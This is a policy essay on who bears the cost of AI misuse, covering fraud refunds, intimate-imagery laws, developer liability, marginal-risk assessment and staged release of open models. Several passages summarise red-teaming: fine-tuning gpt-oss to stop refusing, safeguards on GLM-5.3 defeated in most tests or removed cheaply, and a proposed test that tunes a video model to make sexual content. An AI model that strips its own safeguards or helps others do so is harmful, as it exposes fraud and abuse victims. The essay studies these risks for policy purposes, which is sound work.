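Much of the disagreement disappears when investment scams are left out. UK Finance's figures for all other APP fraud barely changed, from £352 million in 2023 to £355 million in 2025. Those figures include payments abroad, which grew, so other kinds of domestic scam probably did decline.

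It is too early to know whether investment scams also declined. Frontier Economics calculates that if slowly reported scams fell as much as the rest, the total reduction would be £91 million a year instead of £73 million. It considers this plausible because these scams involve larger sums, which gives banks at least as strong a reason to prevent them. But the exclusions from refunds weaken that reason. Investment scams often involve cryptocurrency, and banks do not have to refund payments to an exchange. In a sample of 594 cases from a firm that represents victims, victims took up to 18 months on average to report investment scams, by which time the 13-month limit had passed.

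Some fraud has probably moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023 and then almost tripled. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from an estimated £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though that growth began before the rule and may partly reflect wider use of cryptocurrency. The victims are still individuals, but those who lose money through uncovered payments have no right to a refund.

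If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in losses abroad, its measured costs and benefits would be about equal. On that assumption, Frontier Economics estimates between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million a year, even after adding £18 million for scams that were reported slowly. The estimate excludes the distress that the rule spared people who would otherwise have become victims.

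### Refund rates of 61%, 65% and 88%

Published refund rates differ mostly because they are shares of different totals. The highest rate comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule.

| Rate | Source | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | UK Finance, for 2025 | All APP fraud, including fraud against businesses and payments abroad |
| 65% | Frontier Economics, after the rule began | Consumers' losses over Faster Payments, including most payments to cryptocurrency exchanges |
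| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | Only claims that banks accepted as refundable |

If a victim sends £10,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange and gets nothing back, the loss usually lowers the first two rates but doesn't affect the 88%. The 88% covers only claims that banks accepted as refundable, about 301,500 of the roughly 438,300 that consumers made in the same period, so it leaves out almost a third of claims. It is still below 100% because the accepted claims include amounts above £85,000, deductions of up to £100 and individual payments that banks rejected. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives 97% for in-scope claims, a figure that may leave out some of these amounts.

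The regulator presents its 88% alongside UK Finance's 61% for individuals in 2024, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. UK Finance's figures for both years show a much smaller change, with individuals getting back 61% of their losses in 2024 and 64% in 2025. Some claims that banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule, so the rule's full effect may be larger than this increase.

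A victim's chance of a refund also depends on the bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, although differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the victim had not taken enough care, while others never used that reason. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes to the policy in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow. It also intends to publish data on which online platforms fraudsters use to reach victims.

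### What American victims can recover

American law still protects customers well against payments they did not make. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, the bank has to show that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and a customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. The Act does little for people tricked into sending money, because they authorised the payment. Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, began requiring refunds for some impostor scams in 2023. Other victims mostly depend on their bank's goodwill or on someone freezing the money in time, as the FBI did for the property buyer in Missouri.

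Britain once protected bank customers less than the United States did, but in some cases it now protects them more. In the early 1990s, a British cardholder had to disprove the bank's account of a withdrawal. Today, a British victim of a transfer scam has a stronger right to a refund than an American one.

Copying the British rule would help Americans less than the British results suggest. Most of the money they report losing to investment fraud involves cryptocurrency, and the British rule excludes payments to exchanges. It also excludes all but the smallest businesses, so it would do little about business email compromise.

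### Laws on fake intimate imagery

A refund can't undo the harm of a fake nude, so laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are mostly meant to stop people from making it, spreading it or supplying tools for it.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

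The Act does not ban making a fake in private or distributing a model that can make one. A woman who finds a fake of herself in the gallery of a model-hosting site can use the Act to have the picture removed, but not the fine-tuned model that produced it, because a file of weights is not an image.

The European Union's new ban applies to the tools. It covers placing these AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, and it has applied since 2 December.

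In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through, calls the measure "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban extends beyond systems intended to produce NCII or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not taken adequate safety measures. xAI did not sell Grok as a nudification app, but Grok could fall into this second category if its safeguards were as weak as they were in early January.

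The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so the ban also applies to openly released systems. But it covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only a component until someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Published weights alone may therefore fall outside the ban. A Hugging Face Space that undresses people in photographs looks much more like a complete system.

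It is also unclear what would count as adequate safety measures for weights that anyone can alter. If safeguards had to survive fine-tuning, hardly any capable open image model would qualify. If they only had to work at release, a filter like Stable Diffusion's might be enough, even though users could switch it off. It is also uncertain how the rules apply to model hosts, since a site that stores somebody else's upload may not be the one that places it on the market. A host that runs the system on its own servers would find it harder to argue that it isn't.

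Sharing a fake intimate image without consent was already a crime under British law, and in early 2026 it also became a crime to create one or ask someone else to. These offences could apply to both the requesters and the makers on a 4chan board, if the police can identify them.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, adds duties for companies. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that platforms must remove NCII within 48 hours of notification and prevent people from uploading it again. This would spare victims some of the work of reporting new copies. The Act also provides for bringing AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

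Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence of creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate fake intimate images. This seems to exclude general-purpose models such as Stable Diffusion, although it might cover a variant fine-tuned for undressing people. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes an offence aimed at AI models "optimised" to create child sexual abuse material. That offence applies to the model itself, even without a finished app, but it would also exclude general-purpose models.

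Some of these rules are not yet in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June 2026, and the government has to bring the others into force separately.

| Law | Who must act | In force | General-purpose open models | Model hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Publishers of images; platforms, after a request | Yes, with the removal duty since May 2026 | Not covered | Must remove reported images, but not models |
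| AI Act amendment (EU) | Providers and users of AI systems | Since 2 December 2026 | Possibly, when built into a system with inadequate safeguards | Unclear, especially if they only store models |
| Crime and Policing Act (UK) | Platforms; makers and distributors of purpose-built tools | In part | Apparently not covered | Possibly, if they distribute purpose-built tools |

### Should developers pay?

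None of these laws on intimate imagery requires the developer of an open model to compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not cover purely financial losses such as money sent to a fraudster.

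In the United States, a discussion draft of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promised safety requirements for frontier models, the most capable ones, with civil penalties for violations.

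That would suit a case in which an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer while working on something else. It fits poorly when someone asks for a nude of a colleague or clones a voice to commit fraud, because the model then does what its user intended. The models people use for these purposes are also often small, while the bill concerns frontier models. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft CLAIM Act as making it easier for third parties to sue, but that draft also concerns harm by developers' agents.

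Other proposals address ordinary misuse more directly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

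The main argument for such laws is that they would make developers count the cost of misuse among their own costs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that strict liability gives developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The institute's model legislation would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability to others, such as its customers.

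In a hypothetical case, a company expects to earn $10 million from a hosted image model, which people will misuse to cause $15 million of harm. Removing sexual pictures from the training data would cost $2 million and cut the harm to $3 million. If the company pays for none of the harm, it has no financial reason to remove the pictures. If it pays for all the harm, it removes the pictures and still earns $5 million after paying for the removal and the remaining harm.

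The result changes if the developer gives the model away. Suppose it earns only $3 million from the release, while users gain $30 million. Under strict liability it would lose $2 million even after removing the pictures, so it would not publish the model, although the total benefits would exceed the costs by $28 million. This is the basis of the objection that liability would stop open releases. A negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, would avoid this outcome. A developer that removed the pictures would publish the model and keep $1 million, but the victims would bear the remaining $3 million of harm.

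Developers of open models may be the cheapest cost avoiders before release, though they also object that they can't control what people do with copies. A court could judge them on what they did before release without expecting them to police how people use the model afterward.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. For open weights, that exception could cover much of the misuse, because people often fine-tune a model before making sexual fakes with it. The person who altered the model would be responsible instead, and may be an anonymous hobbyist with no money. A developer could then escape liability because someone had removed its safeguards, even if they were easy to remove. A court could prevent this by asking whether the alteration was foreseeable, but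 this would add to the uncertainty that developers say would make them stop publishing.

An American victim might also struggle to collect from a foreign developer such as Alibaba, the Chinese company whose Wan model seems to have produced most of the videos on the 4chan board. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under the AI LEAD Act, a company deploying the system could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. That could help someone harmed by a commercial nudification site, but not someone harmed by an offender who ran the model at home, since no company deployed it. In either case, the victim would still need to show which model made the image.

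No country has yet tested whether developers would stop publishing weights if they had to pay for misuse. Britain's refund rule is only a loose comparison. A&O Shearman reports that the regulator found no evidence of payment firms leaving the market, but those firms earn money from their service and can inspect each payment. Developers that publish weights often have neither advantage, so they might be much more likely to stop publishing.

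### Whom the law has reached so far

Legislators have mostly placed costs on organisations that handle payments or images and can be found by a regulator. British banks now pay for most domestic transfer scams against individuals. Platforms in the United States pay to remove reported images, and companies that offer image tools in the EU must pay for safeguards or risk breaking the law. Offenders face prosecution if the police can identify them.

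Developers of general-purpose open models have so far paid victims almost nothing, and it is unclear what model hosts must do beyond removing reported images. Victims still bear most of the distress, as well as losses on payments that no refund rule covers. Refunds from banks don't give developers of voice models a reason to be more careful, because banks have no say in whether developers publish the weights.

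## Marginal risk, and whose risk it is

Most of the rules that assign the cost of misuse take effect only once a model is public. Before then, the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights, and a government may have to decide whether to allow it. Both often look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by hosted models, older open models and other technology. Their estimates depend heavily on what they compare the model with and whose losses they count.

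### Six steps and seven kinds of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues based their method for assessing marginal risk on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. For each kind of misuse, an assessor works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who might misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the existing risk: how much of this misuse happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, laws and content moderation.
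4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: misuse that open models add and existing defences do not stop.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, since defences can improve too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will get cheaper.

In the fourth step, assessors can compare an open release with the present situation or with a hypothetical one, such as the same model behind a company's API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe. Grok, for example, is a hosted model that produced images undressing people on request.

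They used the steps to review seven studies, each about a different misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step.

| Misuse | Evidence of added risk in the study | An important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Malware | None | How much damage malware already does |
| Disinformation | None, though it showed that writing gets cheaper | Whether the content persuades anyone, and what spreading it costs |
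| Pandemic pathogens | None | A comparison with information already online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Some | A direct comparison with hosted models |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Some | A comparison with hosted models and Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | None |

"None" in this table does not mean that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with gaps may still be right, but cannot by itself show that open models add risk. On biology, they cite two experiments in which access to a language model did not significantly help people find information for an attack, compared with using the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

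They also worked through all six steps for two misuses. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for NCII, because people had already used open models to make large amounts of it, hosted services could at least try to refuse, and the open models were too small and widespread for anyone to contain. NCII also takes less work than a biological attack once the model has produced its output. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while someone with a fake nude only has to share it to cause harm.

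The low rating for software flaws, from February 2024, is out of date. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 two hosted models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. The rating for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has held up better, because the models that caused the concern are still in circulation and newer ones can make videos.

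### How the US government used the idea

Companies such as Meta and Microsoft, and campaign groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, urged the US telecommunications agency to judge open models by their marginal risk. It did so in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

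- The risk is greater when the weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, including AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

NTIA concluded that open models had increased the risk of NCII and child sexual abuse material compared with both hosted models and older technology. It was less sure about political deepfakes, because people could also make those with hosted models. In January 2024, for example, someone used a company's proprietary voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls discouraging people from voting in New Hampshire.

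The harm that NTIA established most clearly does not meet NTIA's own three conditions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the report links to abuse material, was already public and has only 860 million parameters. No open image model at the time had more than 10 billion. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models below its size threshold, but applying the conditions strictly would have excluded most of the sexual images that people were making.

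NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. According to FedScoop, the agency wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it, and then perhaps limit access to some models. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model was public, when restricting it would achieve much less.

### How developers use it

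Developers now use marginal risk in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that some of these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 comparison of developers' safety policies, lowered Google DeepMind's score because its policy included such a provision.

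OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, the open-weight text model it released in August 2025, is unusually detailed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reasoned that testing the model as released would reveal little, because attackers could alter it. They therefore simulated an attacker with expert staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing. They first trained a copy to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero, and then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

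Wallace and colleagues compared these copies with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, for biology, with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The biology copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and the hacking copy scored below o3 throughout. The biology copy was generally better than the other open models, but another open model usually did about as well as gpt-oss without extra training or web browsing. They concluded that the marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

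The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, since its rivals did not get the same extra training, so the conclusion seems sound for biology and hacking. But the assessment did not cover fraud, although a text model can write scam messages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that policies like this one usually cover only a few severe and irreversible risks. Developers may address fraud and intimate imagery in other policies, but those harms are unlikely to stop a release under this one.

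The newer framework from Tse and colleagues scales scrutiny to a model's general ability. Models that surpass the best hosted ones get the most scrutiny, and models well below them get a simplified evaluation. That makes sense for biological weapons, but an image model years behind the best can still produce a convincing fake nude of a classmate. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for the most capable general-purpose models, so a developer of small image models would need a different one.

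### A model that turns photographs into videos

If a company published an image-to-video model slightly better than Alibaba's Wan, the most likely offenders would be people with a good home computer and a photograph of someone they know, and businesses that would run the model on a paid website.

The existing risk is high because people already use Wan to make such videos and can continue whatever the company decides. Existing defences mostly limit how far a fake spreads. Platforms remove videos that victims report, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a non-profit, Stop NCII, that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

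There is good evidence that people use open video models to make sexual fakes of real people, but much less evidence that another model would create more victims. A new model would add the most risk if it ran on cheaper computers, needed less skill or made sexual videos without further fine-tuning, because each would let more people make fakes. If it only produced sharper pictures, the same people might use it to make more convincing fakes of the same victims.

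The marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline. It is considerable compared with a hosted model that reliably refuses, but may be small compared with Wan. The main uncertainty is still how many people give up when a hosted service refuses them.

### A model that clones voices

A voice-cloning model could help a fraudster use a short recording of a young man to impersonate him on the phone and tell his grandmother he is in trouble. Fraudsters made such calls long before voice cloning existed, relying on panic and a bad phone line. Reported losses are small, though many victims don't report the fraud.

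A grandmother who gets a scam call in her grandson's cloned voice can ring him back, and her bank may question the payment. Cloned voices are convincing enough to make the threat plausible, but no published figures show how many of these calls use an open model. As long as commercial services will clone a voice from public recordings, publishing another open model probably adds little risk.

If all those services began to require proof of the speaker's consent, the open model's marginal risk would rise even though the model had not changed. While hosted services are careless, any open release looks harmless by comparison, so a developer can get a favourable assessment because other companies behave badly.

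### When a small total hides a large change

In an invented example, fraudsters take $100 million a year from banks and $50 million from individuals. After a new model comes out, they take $80 million from banks and $72 million from individuals. Individuals lose 44% more, but the marginal risk looks negligible because total losses rise by only $2 million, or about 1%.

Fraud statistics from Britain and the United States show little sign of such displacement, so this is more a flaw in the method than a description of recent events. But extension to new victims can also be hard to see in a total. If 4,000 people who had never been worth attacking before lost $10,000 each, the extra $40 million would add only 0.2% to a country's fraud losses of $20 billion.

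*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute numbers instead of percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute numbers would show the 4,000 victims, but not whether they were insured companies or uninsured pensioners.

Kapoor and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assessing each misuse separately, so that NCII is not hidden in a combined total with fraud. Assessors could also break down each misuse by victim within the same six steps.

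### Defences that protect someone else

An assessor may list many existing defences without noticing whom they protect. Kapoor and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage in finding software flaws because they have better access to their own systems, and they state that this assumes defenders will invest in the necessary tools. A large bank probably will, but a shop with three employees probably won't, so the same open model carries a higher marginal risk for the shop.

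Open models trail hosted ones in hacking by several months. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. A software company can use that time to fix its products, and its customers benefit without doing anything. But a girl whose classmates will soon be able to make videos from her school photograph can do little to protect herself, even with six months' notice.

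Some defences that institutions own also protect individuals, such as the email providers' filters that Kapoor and colleagues count as a defence against scam emails. Assessors therefore need to check who benefits from each defence, regardless of who runs it.

Tse and colleagues come close to this when they recommend judging a model partly by the resilience of the society that receives it, so the same model might be acceptable in one society but not in another. They treat a society as a single unit, but resilience differs at least as much within a country as between countries. In Britain, for example, a fraud victim's right to a refund depends on how they paid. Doing the third and fifth steps separately for each group would show these differences, but the assessment would take longer and involve more guesswork about small groups.

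### Many small additions

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year suffer some kind of misuse, and that a developer may publish a model if it would add less than 10% to that number. Ten models come out one after another, and each adds 5% to the total at the time. Every model passes when assessors compare it with the one before. After the tenth, there are about 1,630 victims a year, 63% more than at the start.

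Wallace and colleagues warn in their own assessment of gpt-oss that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to boiling a frog slowly, and Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning. The biology results show how this could happen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that on one of OpenAI's tests, the leading open models scored about the same as each other and close to human experts, while the best models of any kind came within five percentage points of the experts.

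Comparing a model with competitors' models can have the same effect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

One solution is to fix the baseline at a date. GovAI lists this among several options for companies, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the technology of 2023 as an example. The paper also finds that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use. In the invented example, a baseline fixed at 1,000 victims would stop the second model, because the first two models together add 10.25%.

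A fixed baseline also has a drawback. By the time the tenth model is ready, the first nine are public and nobody can recall them, so withholding the tenth would prevent only about 78 of the 630 additional cases a year. Its developer could fairly object that this is a small benefit for giving up a useful model, and the developers of the other nine could have said much the same. Assessors need both figures, because comparing a model with the latest release shows how much harm withholding it would prevent, while comparing it with a fixed date shows the cumulative effect of such decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging open releases against earlier open releases, which it calls "a slippery slope".

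The date also has to be one for which data exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from the past frequency of attacks, individual cases and expert judgement. To test this approach, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert for review. For NCII, the best early figures come from the 2023 ten-country survey. Stable Diffusion had been public for nine months by then, so a baseline from that survey would already include some of the harm from open models.

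### Who gets the benefits

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps cannot settle whether to publish a model, because the steps do not include weighing the benefits against the risks or considering the downsides of keeping the model private. Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights most benefit people who could never afford to train a model, such as researchers in poorer countries and developers working in minority languages. NTIA cites accounts that generative AI helped politicians address voters in India's 22 official languages during the country's 2024 election.

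Keeping a model private also harms people who would have benefited from using it. They are even harder to count than victims of misuse, because people seldom know about a tool they never received. Some might use a hosted service instead, but others cannot pay for one or cannot send it confidential data.

Listing both gains and losses for each group would show whether the people who benefit from open release are also the people it harms. A small business might save money by using an open text model but also receive more convincing fake invoices, and its owner could reasonably accept that trade. A woman who appears in a fake video has usually gained nothing from the model used to make it, so the benefits to film-makers do not answer her complaint.

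### An assessment that lists the cost bearers

Some existing work already goes part of the way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names the attacker, the target and the method in each of its scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small company. Assessors could add who is left with the loss after refunds and insurance. For a voice-cloning model, the six steps might then look like this:

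| Step | Person who gets the call | Person whose voice is copied | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Sends savings to a caller who sounds like a relative | Loses control of their voice | Has to investigate, and perhaps refund, the payment |
| Existing risk | Calls without a cloned voice, or with one from a hosted service | Copying by hosted services that do not check consent | Current claims for such scams |
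| Existing defences | Ringing the relative back | Almost none once a recording is online | Warnings and delays before unusual payments |
| Added risk | More calls, or more that succeed | More people able to copy the voice | More claims, where refunds are compulsory |
| Further defences | A family password | Consent checks by hosted services, which an open model avoids | Longer delays for customers at risk |
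| Main uncertainty | How many victims stay silent | Whether people find out about the copying | How many fraudsters would use a hosted service anyway |

The middle column shows that the person whose voice is copied has almost no protection. An assessment without separate columns could miss this by listing the bank's warnings under "existing defences". For an image-to-video model, the columns might cover the people depicted, the platforms that remove the videos, and the schools and police forces that deal with the consequences.

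Developers could collect some of the necessary data before a release. For an image-to-video model, testers could follow Wallace and colleagues' approach and fine-tune a copy to make sexual videos from AI-generated portraits of adults, so that no real person was involved. They could record how many pictures and how much computing and skill this took, then try the same requests on Wan and the leading hosted services to see whether the new model made such videos easier to produce. For a voice model, testers could measure how short a recording it needs to clone a voice and how many hosted services would clone the same voice without proof of consent.

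Other data can come only from outside the company: repeated surveys of victims and of people who make fakes, monthly reports of voice scams, and banks' figures on how much each group of customers lost after refunds.

Most of these figures describe what happens after a release, so they come too late to inform the decision about that model, but they can still inform the next one. If surveys had counted victims before and after Wan appeared, assessors could use the change to estimate the effect of releasing a slightly better model.

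## Release decisions: staged access, safeguards and model hosts

A developer that knows who would bear the harm from a model's misuse has options besides publishing the weights or keeping them private. It can give some people access first, remove an ability before publication, or leave out a function. Model hosts then decide whether to distribute the model and the variants people make from it.

### Six degrees of access

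Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the choices on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most, see results that the developer selects | Google's image model Imagen |
| Staged | Get more access at each step | OpenAI's text model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | The image generator Midjourney |
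| API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's text model GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | Meta's text model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data and code | The multilingual text model BLOOM |

The biggest step in a staged release is from API access to downloadable weights. A developer cannot undo this step, so waiting has value whenever the developer expects to learn more in the meantime.

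A developer can also vet the people who download a model. Solaiman considers this unreliable because any of them can share the file, although it still makes access somewhat harder. Leaks can also cut a planned delay short. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### GPT-2 and the purpose of a delay

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias,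 prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

During the delay, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions. One studied how easily the model's disinformation fooled people, and another studied how extremists might use the model. In May the company also published sample texts from all four versions, which outsiders could use to train people and software to recognise the largest version's output about six months before anyone could download it.

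OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 on the public forums it watched, but found no actual misuse there. This is weak evidence that delaying the model's full release worked. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and skilled criminals are harder to observe. It was also still difficult to make GPT-2 write convincing messages without human supervision, so there might have been little misuse even without the delay.

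The delay could last only until someone else published a similar model. A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University each reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to researchers, but the Brown group published its model, partly to show that GPT-2 could be reproduced.

### A head start for software makers

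Delaying a release helps most when someone can use the time to fix the weakness that attackers would exploit. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

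While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and each fix protects everyone who installs the update. But finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. But many of the reports were only weeks old, so the count of 75 is a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers eventually fixed.

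Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) added about 150 organisations to the project and predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By mid-September, about five months after the first announcement, the Chinese company Z.AI had already published the weights of one, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it too could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

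Z.AI had delayed its release as well. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is built into the weights that users download, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards.

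Attackers with AI tools still target institutions. The committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### What individuals could do with a head start

Most people could do little with a similar head start on a voice-cloning or video model. They could take down their own photographs but not the copies on other people's phones, and they would have no equivalent of a software update to install. Any benefit would have to come from organisations acting for them.

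A bank with early access to a voice-cloning model could test whether a clone of a customer's voice passes its telephone identity checks, and replace those checks before fraudsters try. It could also decide which payments to pause. Anthropic reports that early access to Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic does not explain how the model helped, and a bank might examine a transfer of that size anyway, so the case is weak evidence that early access would protect a pensioner about to send £2,000.

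Phone networks could use the time to block calls that display a false number, which would make it harder to pose as a relative or a bank. Detecting the cloned voice itself would mean analysing private calls, and false alarms would be a problem. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice, a detector that caught every clone but wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one, and many people would soon ignore it.

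Social media platforms could train detectors on samples of a new model's output before its release, much as OpenAI's samples made possible for text. But for intimate imagery, a platform also needs to know whether the person shown consented, which it cannot learn from the picture. A forum with little moderation, such as 4chan, might not use the detector.

Developers would also have to choose different partners. Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations in Project Glasswing, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No helpline for victims of intimate-image abuse would meet that standard. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors can criticise a model without fear of losing access. For a video model, such a board could give early access to victims' organisations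 and the platforms that will have to remove the fakes.

Developers can also learn from a staged release. Kamachee and colleagues suggest offering a video model on the developer's own servers first, then letting customers fine-tune it there, and only later publishing the weights. If many early users asked the model to undress people, the developer could try to remove that ability before publishing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the English-language technical reports on ten popular open video models. They acknowledge that staged release burdens small developers and universities more than large companies.

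### Safeguards that survive publication

A safeguard survives publication only if it is part of the weights. One approach is to remove sexual pictures from the training data so that the model doesn't learn to make them. Users can still fine-tune the model to make them, but this takes more work than switching off a filter.

The best example of success is Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI trained on filtered data. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 on Civitai and only 186 of version 2. But version 2 was also unpopular for other purposes. The ratios they report imply about 76,000 non-sexual variants of version 1 and only 930 of version 2. The sexual share of all variants therefore fell from about a third to a sixth.

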